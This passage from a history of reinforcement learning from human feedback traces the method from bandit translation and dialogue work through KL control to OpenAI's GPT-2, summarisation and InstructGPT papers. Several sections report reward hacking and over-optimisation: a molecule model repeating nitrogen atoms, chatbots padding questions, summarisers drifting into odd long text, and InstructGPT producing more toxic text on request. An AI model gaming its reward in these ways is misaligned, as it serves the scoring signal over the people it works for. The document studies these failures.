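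Suppose a sentence has two equally likely translations, A and B, and the only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, so its average is 0.5. A user would give A a loss of 0.8 and B a loss of 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, showing A lowers the weight by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which reduces A's probability from 50 to 45 per cent. Showing B raises the weight by 0.05, which makes B slightly less likely although it is the better translation. But because A's loss is larger, the weight falls by 0.075 on average, which makes B more likely.

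This is a policy gradient method, because the average update follows the direction that reduces the expected loss fastest. Sokolov and colleagues proved that the method converges, though not necessarily to the best policy.

In their experiment, a program supplied the feedback using BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. A system trained on European Parliament proceedings chose among its own candidate translations of news commentary, and its BLEU score rose from 25.8 to 27.1. A system trained on translated news commentary scored 28.5. The researchers also adapted Yue and Joachims's 2009 dueling bandit algorithm, which reached 27.3. They objected that it needs feedback on two translations at each step, twice as much as their own method, and that users may not be willing to give it.

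Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended the method to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. They also tried subtracting the average of earlier losses from each new loss. If that average is 0.5, B's loss of 0.2 counts as −0.3, so showing B now makes it more likely. With simulated feedback, their French–English system gained 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks.

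### Noisy raters, simulated and real

People can contradict themselves when they rate translations, unlike a program that computes BLEU. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested how much inconsistency a translation system can tolerate. In the abstract, they already call machine translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". They used A2C, the algorithm Christiano and colleagues used to train their Atari agents, on German–English and Chinese–English TED talks.

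The program distorted its scores in three ways, one of which was adding random noise. To make the noise realistic, the researchers studied 7,200 translations that several people had rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily receive individual ratings anywhere from 20 to 80.

| Feature of human ratings | How the program imitated it | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|---|
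| Coarse scales | Rounded the score | None with six or more levels |
| Inconsistent raters | Added random noise at the human level | About 30 per cent smaller |
| Harsh or generous raters | Raised the score to a power, so that 0.5 became 0.25 or 0.71, for example | At most 10 per cent smaller for most settings |

Without distortion, the average score of the translations rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. The system therefore worked well with realistic noise. However, the simulated errors were independent, so they tended to cancel out over many ratings. Real raters may share a misunderstanding, which more ratings would not correct.

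Real ratings were much less useful in a study at eBay, where Julia Kreutzer of Heidelberg was an intern. Visitors to eBay's Spanish site could see the English original of a product title and rate its translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, collected about 148,000 such ratings for 69,412 titles. Training on them lowered the model's BLEU score from 28.4 to 28.2, as did training on randomised ratings.

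Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, and their ratings did not correlate with the users'. Users gave the translated title for a packet of bean seeds an average of 1.0 stars, while the experts gave it 4.66. eBay had not told users what the stars meant, and the researchers could not rule out that people were rating the product, its picture or the whole transaction. The experts also agreed poorly with one another. Most product titles are strings of keywords, which are hard to rate.

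One version of the system used a reward model trained on the star ratings. The predicted rating of the system's translations rose from 53.9 to 55.4, but BLEU did not improve, and the number of edits needed to match the reference rose from 58 to 64 per 100 words. The reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same pattern in Atari games that year.

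Training on users' clicks worked better. When a Spanish-speaking user searched for a product and clicked on a translated title, eBay recorded the words of the search. One user searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura". The researchers rewarded the system for using words from the query, such as "candado". This raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 46 to 68 per cent. BLEU rose to 34.5, but the system reached 34.4 without the word reward, mainly by imitating eBay's earlier translations. The clicks therefore improved word choice more than overall translation quality.

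### Ratings against comparisons

The eBay result raised the question of how to collect reliable judgements. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had 16 university students rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 other people compare the same translations in 400 pairs. They repeated some items to check whether each person's judgements were consistent. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

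| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for strict and generous raters | 0.28 | – |
| The same, after also removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Agreement of people with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

People were more consistent with themselves when they compared translations than when they rated them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers can correct ratings for each person's habits, which they can't do with comparisons. If one student's ratings average 2 and another's average 4, subtracting each student's average makes them comparable. Comparisons were also hard to make when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

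The researchers then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. For the second, they used the Bradley–Terry formula "following Christiano et al.", so university language researchers were borrowing from the OpenAI–DeepMind paper by 2018. To keep the models from memorising so few judgements, they added 90,000 translations with automatic scores.

Reinforcement learning with the rating-based reward model raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1. The comparison-based model raised it to 27.8, and training on the 800 ratings without a reward model raised it to 27.5. The reward models probably helped because they could also score translations that nobody had rated.

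This is evidence that comparisons do not always work better than ratings, but it does not show that ratings work better. The second reward model was trained on only 400 pairs, and the final translations were scored automatically rather than by people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later objected that work on summarisation and language modelling had promoted comparisons without evaluating their reliability. Ibarz and colleagues had at least measured people's error rates on Atari clips.

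### A reward model for telephone conversations

Dialogue researchers at Cambridge had combined a learned reward with active queries two years earlier. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone system that recommended restaurants. A successful call earned 20 points minus one for each turn of the conversation. Success was hard to judge because a real caller's goal was unknown, and paid test callers often reported success despite forgetting to ask for an address.

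A neural network condensed each conversation into 64 numbers, from which a Gaussian process predicted the chance of success. The Gaussian process also allowed for errors in the callers' answers. After the first 50 calls, the system asked for feedback only if the predicted chance lay between 15 and 85 per cent. Otherwise it used the prediction as the reward. The reward model and the policy learned at the same time, starting without any ratings.

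In three training runs of 850 calls each, the system requested feedback about 150 times per run. Callers rated 90.9 per cent of the last 350 calls as successful, compared with 87.1 per cent for a system that requested feedback on every call and treated every answer as correct. When the new system did not request feedback, its prediction matched the caller's rating about 95 per cent of the time. But it identified only about half of the failures, because most of its examples were successes.

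Su and colleagues cited both Daniel and colleagues' work on robot grasping and the Marburg–Darmstadt work on action ranking, so their system has a documented link to preference-based reinforcement learning. They knew of earlier research in which users ranked pairs of dialogues, but considered that approach too costly for real applications. Their policy had a much easier choice than a language model does, because it picked one of 20 types of action and templates supplied the wording.

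### Holding a model near its starting point

A model that generates text can earn a high reward for text that nobody would want to read. KL control prevents this by penalising the model for moving away from a fixed earlier version of itself. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences, with melodies and molecules as its examples, and appeared at a conference in 2017. Four of the six researchers were at Google Brain, three of them also at universities or a research institute, and the other two were at the University of Cambridge.

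The researchers first trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63 per cent of their notes belonged to excessive repetitions. The researchers then wrote rewards based on music theory, such as one for staying in key. Because these rules described only part of what makes a melody pleasant, the network had to follow them without forgetting what it had learned from real songs.

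They kept an unchanged copy of the network and trained another copy to maximise the average of

reward / c + log p − log π

where p is the probability that the unchanged copy gives to the chosen note, π is the probability that the trained copy gives to it, and c sets the strength of the reward. The term log p favours notes that the original network finds plausible. The term −log π favours variety, because it is small when the trained network is certain of its choice. Averaged over the trained network's choices, log π − log p is the KL divergence between the two networks.

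Suppose the original network gives note A a probability of 0.9 and note B a probability of 0.1, and the rules give B a reward of 1 and A nothing. Without a penalty, the network would learn always to play B. If c is 1, playing B every time still earns 1 but incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30, which is worse than not changing at all. The best probabilities are proportional to

p × exp(reward / c)

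This gives B a probability of 0.23. A smaller c gives the reward more weight, so B's probability rises to 0.45 when c is 0.5 and to 0.94 when c is 0.2. A note that has zero probability under the original network stays at zero, however large its reward.

Jaques and colleagues took KL control from a branch of control theory and credited Emanuel Todorov's 2007 work, among others. A 2012 method by Konrad Rawlik and colleagues had measured a policy's distance from the previous policy, as the 2016 Darmstadt method later did, and another method had measured it from a policy that chose all actions equally often. Jaques and colleagues' new step was to measure it from a network already trained on data. OpenAI later used a penalty of this kind for language models.

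Excessive repetition almost disappeared from the melodies, and online listeners significantly preferred them to the original network's. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original network gave its notes probabilities close to those of random notes.

The penalty did not stop every form of reward hacking. In the molecule experiment, the network earned high rewards by writing a single nitrogen atom again and again or producing long chains of carbon. Such simple sequences were already fairly likely under the original network, so the penalty for moving towards them was small. The researchers had to add special penalties for both kinds of sequence.

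At MIT, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used KL control to train chatbots on people's reactions. They recorded 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. The rewards included positive sentiment in the person's reply, longer conversations, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions.

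Without the penalty, one chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 words or symbols, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Chatbots with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. On five seven-point scales, people gave the best of these a total score of 14.7, compared with 11.9 for the chatbot without the penalty. But the rewards captured only part of what makes a good conversation. People reacted more positively to the trained chatbots than to the starting model, but did not rate their quality higher.

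People could also vote each of the chatbot's replies up or down, but they seldom did. A chatbot trained on these votes received lower ratings than one trained on the sentiment of people's replies. The researchers concluded that explicit feedback does not scale. This holds for volunteers trying to have a conversation, but a company can pay people to give feedback.

### Learning what makes a good summary

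Among these language tasks, work on summarisation came closest to the 2017 method. In *APRIL* (2018), Gao, Meyer and Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed a system that learns from a user's comparisons of summaries. The system shares its name with a 2012 method by Akrour and colleagues, and Gao, Meyer and Gurevych class it as preference-based reinforcement learning.

They objected that the comparison-based version of bandit structured prediction needed hundreds of thousands of answers, even from a simulated user who made no mistakes. It used each answer for only one update. It also tended to pair summaries of very different quality for comparison, which quickly identifies the bad ones but not the best.

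Their system works in two phases. In the first, the user compares summaries, and the system fits a Bradley–Terry model to those comparisons. In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm builds a summary by selecting sentences from the documents, and its reward is the summary's position in the learned ranking. For example, a summary that ranks above 7,000 of 10,000 others earns 0.7. The user is needed only for the first phase, but has to repeat it for every new topic because the system learns a separate ranking for each set of documents.

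In *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) reported that users could easily give reliable preferences between summaries. Their system also outperformed the best earlier comparison-based method with real users.

The same Darmstadt laboratory and Bar-Ilan University then trained a reward model that worked for new articles. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) started from a problem with ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, which counts the phrases shared with a reference summary. The researchers compared ROUGE scores with existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The correlation was below 0.3, and more than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to the raters. A system trained to maximise ROUGE would therefore learn to produce many summaries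 that people don't like.

Their reward model took only the article and the summary as input, so it needed no reference summary. They trained it either to predict the ratings or to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating, using the Bradley–Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss. With five summaries per article, the second method gave ten pairs per article.

Training the reward model to predict the better of two summaries generally worked best, whereas ratings had worked better in the Heidelberg translation study. The two results do not conflict, because Böhm and colleagues derived their pairs from ratings instead of asking people to compare summaries. Their result supports using the Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model, but it does not show whether people give more reliable ratings or comparisons.

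Summarisation systems trained with this reward received higher human ratings than systems trained on ROUGE or by imitation. OpenAI, which was training language models on human comparisons at the time, called the study concurrent work. This suggests that the two projects developed independently.

### The missing scale

The language projects used small, specialised models. The Heidelberg reliability study used a network trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs, which could only translate from German to English. Böhm and colleagues used BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, but only inside the reward model. They left BERT's weights unchanged because they had few ratings and adapting it would have taken too much computing power.

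None of these projects paid for new human judgements on a large scale. The Heidelberg study relied on 30 students, and the summarisation study reused another group's ratings. eBay had far more ratings but no control over how people gave them. The 800 careful ratings improved a translation system but the 148,000 casual ones did not, so a larger project would have needed instructions and quality checks as well as more raters.

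Each project also defined its reward for one task. A summariser could not be trained on a count of matching query words, or a translator on a restaurant system's success rate. None of the projects combined a reward model trained on human judgements with KL control. Jaques's chatbots used a KL penalty but scored people's reactions with hand-written formulas. The Heidelberg researchers used a reward model and recognised the danger that KL control addresses, but dealt with it by sampling mostly translations to which the system already assigned high probability.

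## From fine-tuning GPT-2 to InstructGPT

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) combined a learned reward model with a KL penalty to fine-tune the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a general-purpose language model trained on web pages. Its co-authors included Christiano, Brown and Amodei, who had worked on the 2017 method. OpenAI then revised the pipeline twice, first to produce better summaries and then to build InstructGPT.

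### The reward and its penalty

GPT-2's four tasks were to continue book passages in a happy style, continue them in a vividly descriptive style, summarise news articles, and summarise posts from the online forum Reddit. For each prompt, a labeller hired through the company Scale AI read four texts and picked the best. Offering four texts instead of two made better use of the time spent reading the prompt. In an earlier version, labellers rated texts from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed.

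The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a score. It predicted the labeller's choice with Luce's rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. If the four texts score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the predicted probability that the labeller picks the first is e² / (e² + e + e + 1) = 0.53.

PPO then trained another copy of GPT-2 to maximise

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

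where r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the trained model gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the KL control that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies and chatbots.

For news summaries, β was 0.1. Suppose one summary scores 2, and the trained model is 1,000 times as likely to write it as the original model. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, and multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.69, so the final reward is 1.31. A second summary scores only 1.5, but the trained model is just twice as likely to write it. Its penalty is 0.07, so its final reward is 1.43, higher than the first summary's. A factor of 1,000 is not extreme for a whole summary, because GPT-2 writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and making each of 75 tokens about 10 per cent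 more likely is enough.

The penalty kept the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model had trained. In the style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent, because labellers judged only the style. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and replaced the labellers with a program that scored how positive a text was, the model produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

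### Happy continuations and copied summaries

For the style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for descriptiveness. Another 15,000 choices brought no clear gain. Using human judgement was also worthwhile, since 77 per cent of the time labellers preferred the happy continuations of the model trained on people's choices to those of a model trained on the program's scores.

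Summaries were harder, and after training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. About 28 per cent of the Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2 per cent did so when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the fine-tuned model may not have learned to do this from the reward model.

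Labellers preferred the model's copied summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles. But the model did slightly worse than copying the first three sentences of each text, which requires no training.

The model may have learned to copy because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Labellers may also have used copying as a sign of accuracy, since checking for it is much quicker than checking facts.

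The labellers, whose judgements trained the reward model, also often disagreed with the researchers. Two researchers picked the same best text about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The paper's main text gives the agreement between researchers and labellers as 38 per cent for happy continuations and 46 per cent for Reddit summaries. An appendix lists those two figures as agreement among labellers, and gives 44 and 38 per cent for agreement between researchers and labellers.

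### Batches and closer contact with labellers

Part of the trouble came from collecting feedback continuously, as in 2017. In the main summary experiments, labellers judged the latest model's texts while it was still training, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times. By the time the system identified a careless labeller, their answers could already have influenced the training. A bug in any component also broke the whole run. Continuous feedback did seem to improve the summaries, though it made no difference for the style tasks. About two thirds of the time, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model whose reward model had learned only from the original GPT-2's texts.

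One bug showed how little contact the labellers had with the researchers. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that labellers would rate as badly as possible. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run.

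In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed when comparisons were collected and how labellers were supervised. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches. They also trained the labellers directly, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements in video calls. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

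Labellers now chose between two summaries and agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because chance agreement between two options is 50 per cent. But labellers now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

Stiennon and colleagues also re-examined the strange preference for copied news sentences. In a sample of 143 comparisons, they found 20 in which a labeller had rated the article's first three sentences at least three points higher than the human summary on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those human summaries left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article, so the labellers had good reasons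 for many of these ratings. On Reddit posts, the new labellers rated copied sentences poorly, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the human summary 97 per cent of the time. This suggests that the earlier Reddit labels were at fault, though the researchers had also removed some of the worst human summaries from the data.

### Better summaries than people had written

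The 2020 models had the same design as GPT-3, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and ran PPO with a KL penalty for diverging from the imitating model.

Labellers preferred the smaller human-feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate, the figure was 43 per cent. The larger human-feedback model did even better, partly because its summaries were longer, but labellers still preferred them about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length. It also summarised news articles well, although its human feedback had covered only Reddit posts.

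The experiment doesn't show that collecting comparisons is a better use of effort than collecting demonstrations. The imitating models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of careful work. For a fair test, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to put the same effort into collecting expert summaries for a model to imitate, and they didn't have the resources to do that.

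### Optimising the reward model too hard

A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. The average penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by β. Three of the 1.3-billion-parameter models used the same early reward model and differed only in β:

| β | KL divergence from the starting model | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |

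Halving β made the divergence five times as large. The final 6.7-billion-parameter model also used a β of 0.05 and reached a divergence of 14, so the average penalty was 0.7.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of models in this way and asked labellers to compare their summaries with human ones. Moderate training against the reward model improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model's scores kept rising but the labellers liked the summaries less. At a divergence of 250, the summaries were long and full of odd phrasing, though they still conveyed the gist of the post. This decline in quality is known as over-optimisation. Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained new Atari agents against frozen reward models.

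Tests with artificial summaries revealed some errors in the reward models that a model trained with them could exploit. The reward models favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the new version only about 65 per cent of the time, while other people preferred it 76 per cent of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model preferred a human summary with "What should I do?" added to the end about two thirds of the time, although the posters were not asking for advice. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where that question is common, which may explain the mistake. The larger reward model usually avoided this mistake but was worse than the smaller one at recognising that a title repeated twice is a poor summary.

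The problem does not seem to be specific to PPO. Best-of-N, a simpler method, trains no new policy and instead generates N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers found their summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the starting model. As N grew, summaries chosen by ROUGE, an automatic score, stopped improving sooner than those chosen by the learned reward, and at a much lower quality.

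### From summaries to instructions

Only about 4 per cent of the requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a summary. Nearly half asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, and others asked for ideas, answers or a rewritten paragraph. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and screened them for their ability to recognise sensitive content.

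GPT-3's customers seldom wrote plain instructions, because the model was built to continue text. The contractors therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. Most later prompts came from customers who tried early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, where a notice told them that the company might use their prompts for training. The training data had three parts:

| Training stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What contractors added |
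|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A model answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), GPT-3 learned to imitate the contractors' answers. This gave the later stages a model that already tried to follow instructions.

To provide training data for the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 prompts gave at least 199,000 pairs before the researchers removed ties. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model memorised the data in a single pass. They solved this by using all the pairs from one prompt in the same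 update, which also reduced computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a policy with 175 billion. A larger one might have predicted choices better, but training one was less stable and would have needed far more computing power.

In the last stage, PPO trained the model to maximise

average of [r − β log(π / π_SFT)] + γ × average of log π(ordinary text)

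where π_SFT is the probability under the supervised model. The first average covers the model's answers, with β set to 0.02. The second covers samples of GPT-3's original training text, with γ set to 27.8, and rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well.

Ouyang and colleagues added the second average because PPO alone had made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension. They called this decline an "alignment tax". A stronger KL penalty reduced the reward considerably and still did not restore the test results. Mixing in the original text reversed most of the decline, with little effect on contractors' preferences.

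### What improved

In 85 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was the same size. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

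Reinforcement learning produced only part of this improvement. A good prompt helped GPT-3, supervised fine-tuning helped more, and PPO added a further gain. The type of data also mattered. GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, did worse than the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to the collections' focus on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing.

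InstructGPT also invented facts less often. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41 to 21 per cent.

Contractors who had supplied the training data also judged most of the results, so the model might have learned only their personal tastes. To check, the researchers hired other contractors from the same companies, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In another test, they trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors and predicted the choices of the rest. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, slightly below the 72.4 per cent for contractors in the training group. InstructGPT had therefore learned preferences that the contractors shared, but the tests gave little evidence about other groups of people. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three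 quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day by a computer that performs a million billion operations a second. These figures don't include the contractors' time.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default language models on the company's API. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to a product. The API models learned from the same human feedback as those in the InstructGPT paper, but by a slightly different training method.

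### What did not improve

InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, which compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences. An unbiased model should give both sentences the same probability. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT scored as more biased. Ouyang and colleagues noted that it seemed more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype, so the bias score may partly reflect general confidence.

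InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request there was no difference, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more than GPT-3 did. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The training encouraged this, because contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the data, though they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

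The model also accepted false premises and hedged on simple questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from the feedback. They had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging in general. The model also still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests, even when the researchers mixed the original training text into its fine-tuning.

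### One decision per answer

The pipeline still had the reward model and policy training of 2017, but the learning problem had changed.

| Work | Policy before reinforcement learning | Human judgement | Reward model during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Untrained | Better of two clips | Updated throughout |
| Ziegler and colleagues, main summary models | GPT-2 | Best of four texts | Retrained 19 times |
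| Stiennon and colleagues | Model that imitated Reddit summaries | Better of two texts | Fixed |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 that had imitated contractors' answers | Ranking of four to nine texts | Fixed |

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit because the model's answer to one prompt had no effect on the next, whereas an Atari agent's mistake can spoil the rest of the game. Within each answer, PPO still treated every token as an action and applied the KL penalty token by token. But the reward model scored only the finished answer, without assigning credit to individual tokens.

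Comparisons were also fairer than in 2017 because both answers started from the same prompt, just as the short runs in the 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues started from the same state. A language model can generate as many answers to a prompt as needed without a special simulator.

The starting model had also changed. People had to teach the Atari agents from scratch, whereas GPT-3 could already write many kinds of text. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. The researchers could therefore use much less reinforcement learning. During PPO, the models wrote 2 million answers in the GPT-2 experiments, 1 million for the Reddit summaries, and 256,000 for InstructGPT, where this came to about eight per prompt.

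Most comparisons also used outputs from earlier models. In the final Reddit data, only about 23 per cent of comparisons included a summary by a model already trained with reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, most of the ranked answers came from supervised models and some from earlier PPO models. Labellers could therefore work without waiting for a training run, but they could not correct the reward model's mistakes during one. Until the next batch of comparisons, the KL penalty was the main protection against over-optimisation.

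## Who gets cited for the method

In the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games". As sources they cited two company papers, the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and the 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues. Other researchers start the history earlier:

| Account | Starting point | What it traces |
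|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Company papers from 2017 and 2018 | Alignment methods |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | French papers from 2012 and 2014 | The algorithm |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023 | French and German papers from 2011 | The learning problem |
| Lambert and colleagues, 2023 | A French logic textbook from 1662 | The assumptions behind the method |

### The references in the InstructGPT paper

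The conference version of the InstructGPT paper has 69 references. None is to Akrour, Fürnkranz, Wilson, Cheng, Wirth, Knox, or Bradley and Terry. Only two of the references date from before 2016: a 2013 paper on recognising sentiment in sentences and a report on the results of a 2015 translation workshop.

Lack of space does not explain the omissions. Ouyang and colleagues also released a longer version with 91 references, which cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but none of the older work on preferences. The conference version drops 23 of these references and adds one, a 2022 paper from Anthropic on training an assistant with RLHF. Some of the researchers also knew of the university work, since Christiano and Leike had credited it in 2017.

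Ouyang and colleagues did cite university research on language. They listed four papers that had applied RLHF to summarisation, including the Darmstadt study by Böhm and colleagues. They wrote that the summarisation work was influenced by earlier uses of human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and four other language tasks. For these they cited nine papers, including Jaques's chatbots at MIT and the eBay translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues. These papers get credit for bringing human feedback to language, but OpenAI and DeepMind get credit for the method itself.

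The selection is also a little odd. It includes the eBay study, where star ratings did not help, but leaves out the Heidelberg reliability study from the same year. That study had a reward model trained on human comparisons, which is much closer to InstructGPT's.

The InstructGPT team mostly cited OpenAI's own recent papers for the technical steps. They cited only the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues for the reward model's loss, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula. They gave no separate source when describing the KL penalty, although they cited Jaques's chatbots, which had been trained with such a penalty, as work on dialogue.

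The passage on origins comes under the heading "Research on alignment and learning from human feedback", which helps explain its starting date. In the longer version, Ouyang and colleagues contrasted their work with earlier alignment research, which they considered rather abstract, and said they had tested its techniques in a product. They conceded in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but argued that these companies usually want a model that does well at one particular use, rather than to make progress in aligning general-purpose models.

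A history of alignment research can defensibly begin in 2017, because the earlier researchers had other goals. The French team wanted to program swarm robots, and the Marburg and Darmstadt researchers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to non-numerical advice. But "originally developed" refers to the technique, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) states that it follows an existing approach. The French team had also trained simple robots in simulated environments, so the description fits the earlier work too.

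### Starting in 2011 or in 1662

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF "in its modern guise" to preference-based reinforcement learning, which they say Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced independently in 2011. Hüllermeier co-wrote both the survey and the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues, so he had first-hand knowledge but also a stake in who gets credit. Christiano and colleagues provide outside support for crediting Akrour's team, whose work they named as the model for their 2017 method. There is less outside support for crediting Cheng's team, because the 2017 method does not rank actions.

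The survey also mentions older research in which people trained agents directly, including work on human rewards (2001), advice about actions (2005) and criticism of actions (2010). Kaufmann and colleagues put this research in a separate group, with TAMER and COACH, because it uses the feedback directly instead of inferring a goal from it.

How strictly one defines RLHF affects the date. For the main part of their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues selected methods that meet four criteria:

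- The system learns a reward model and trains a policy on it.
- Human feedback is the only source of information about the goal.
- People give the feedback interactively, during training.
- The agent does not have to wait for the feedback, and the person does not have to be present all the time.

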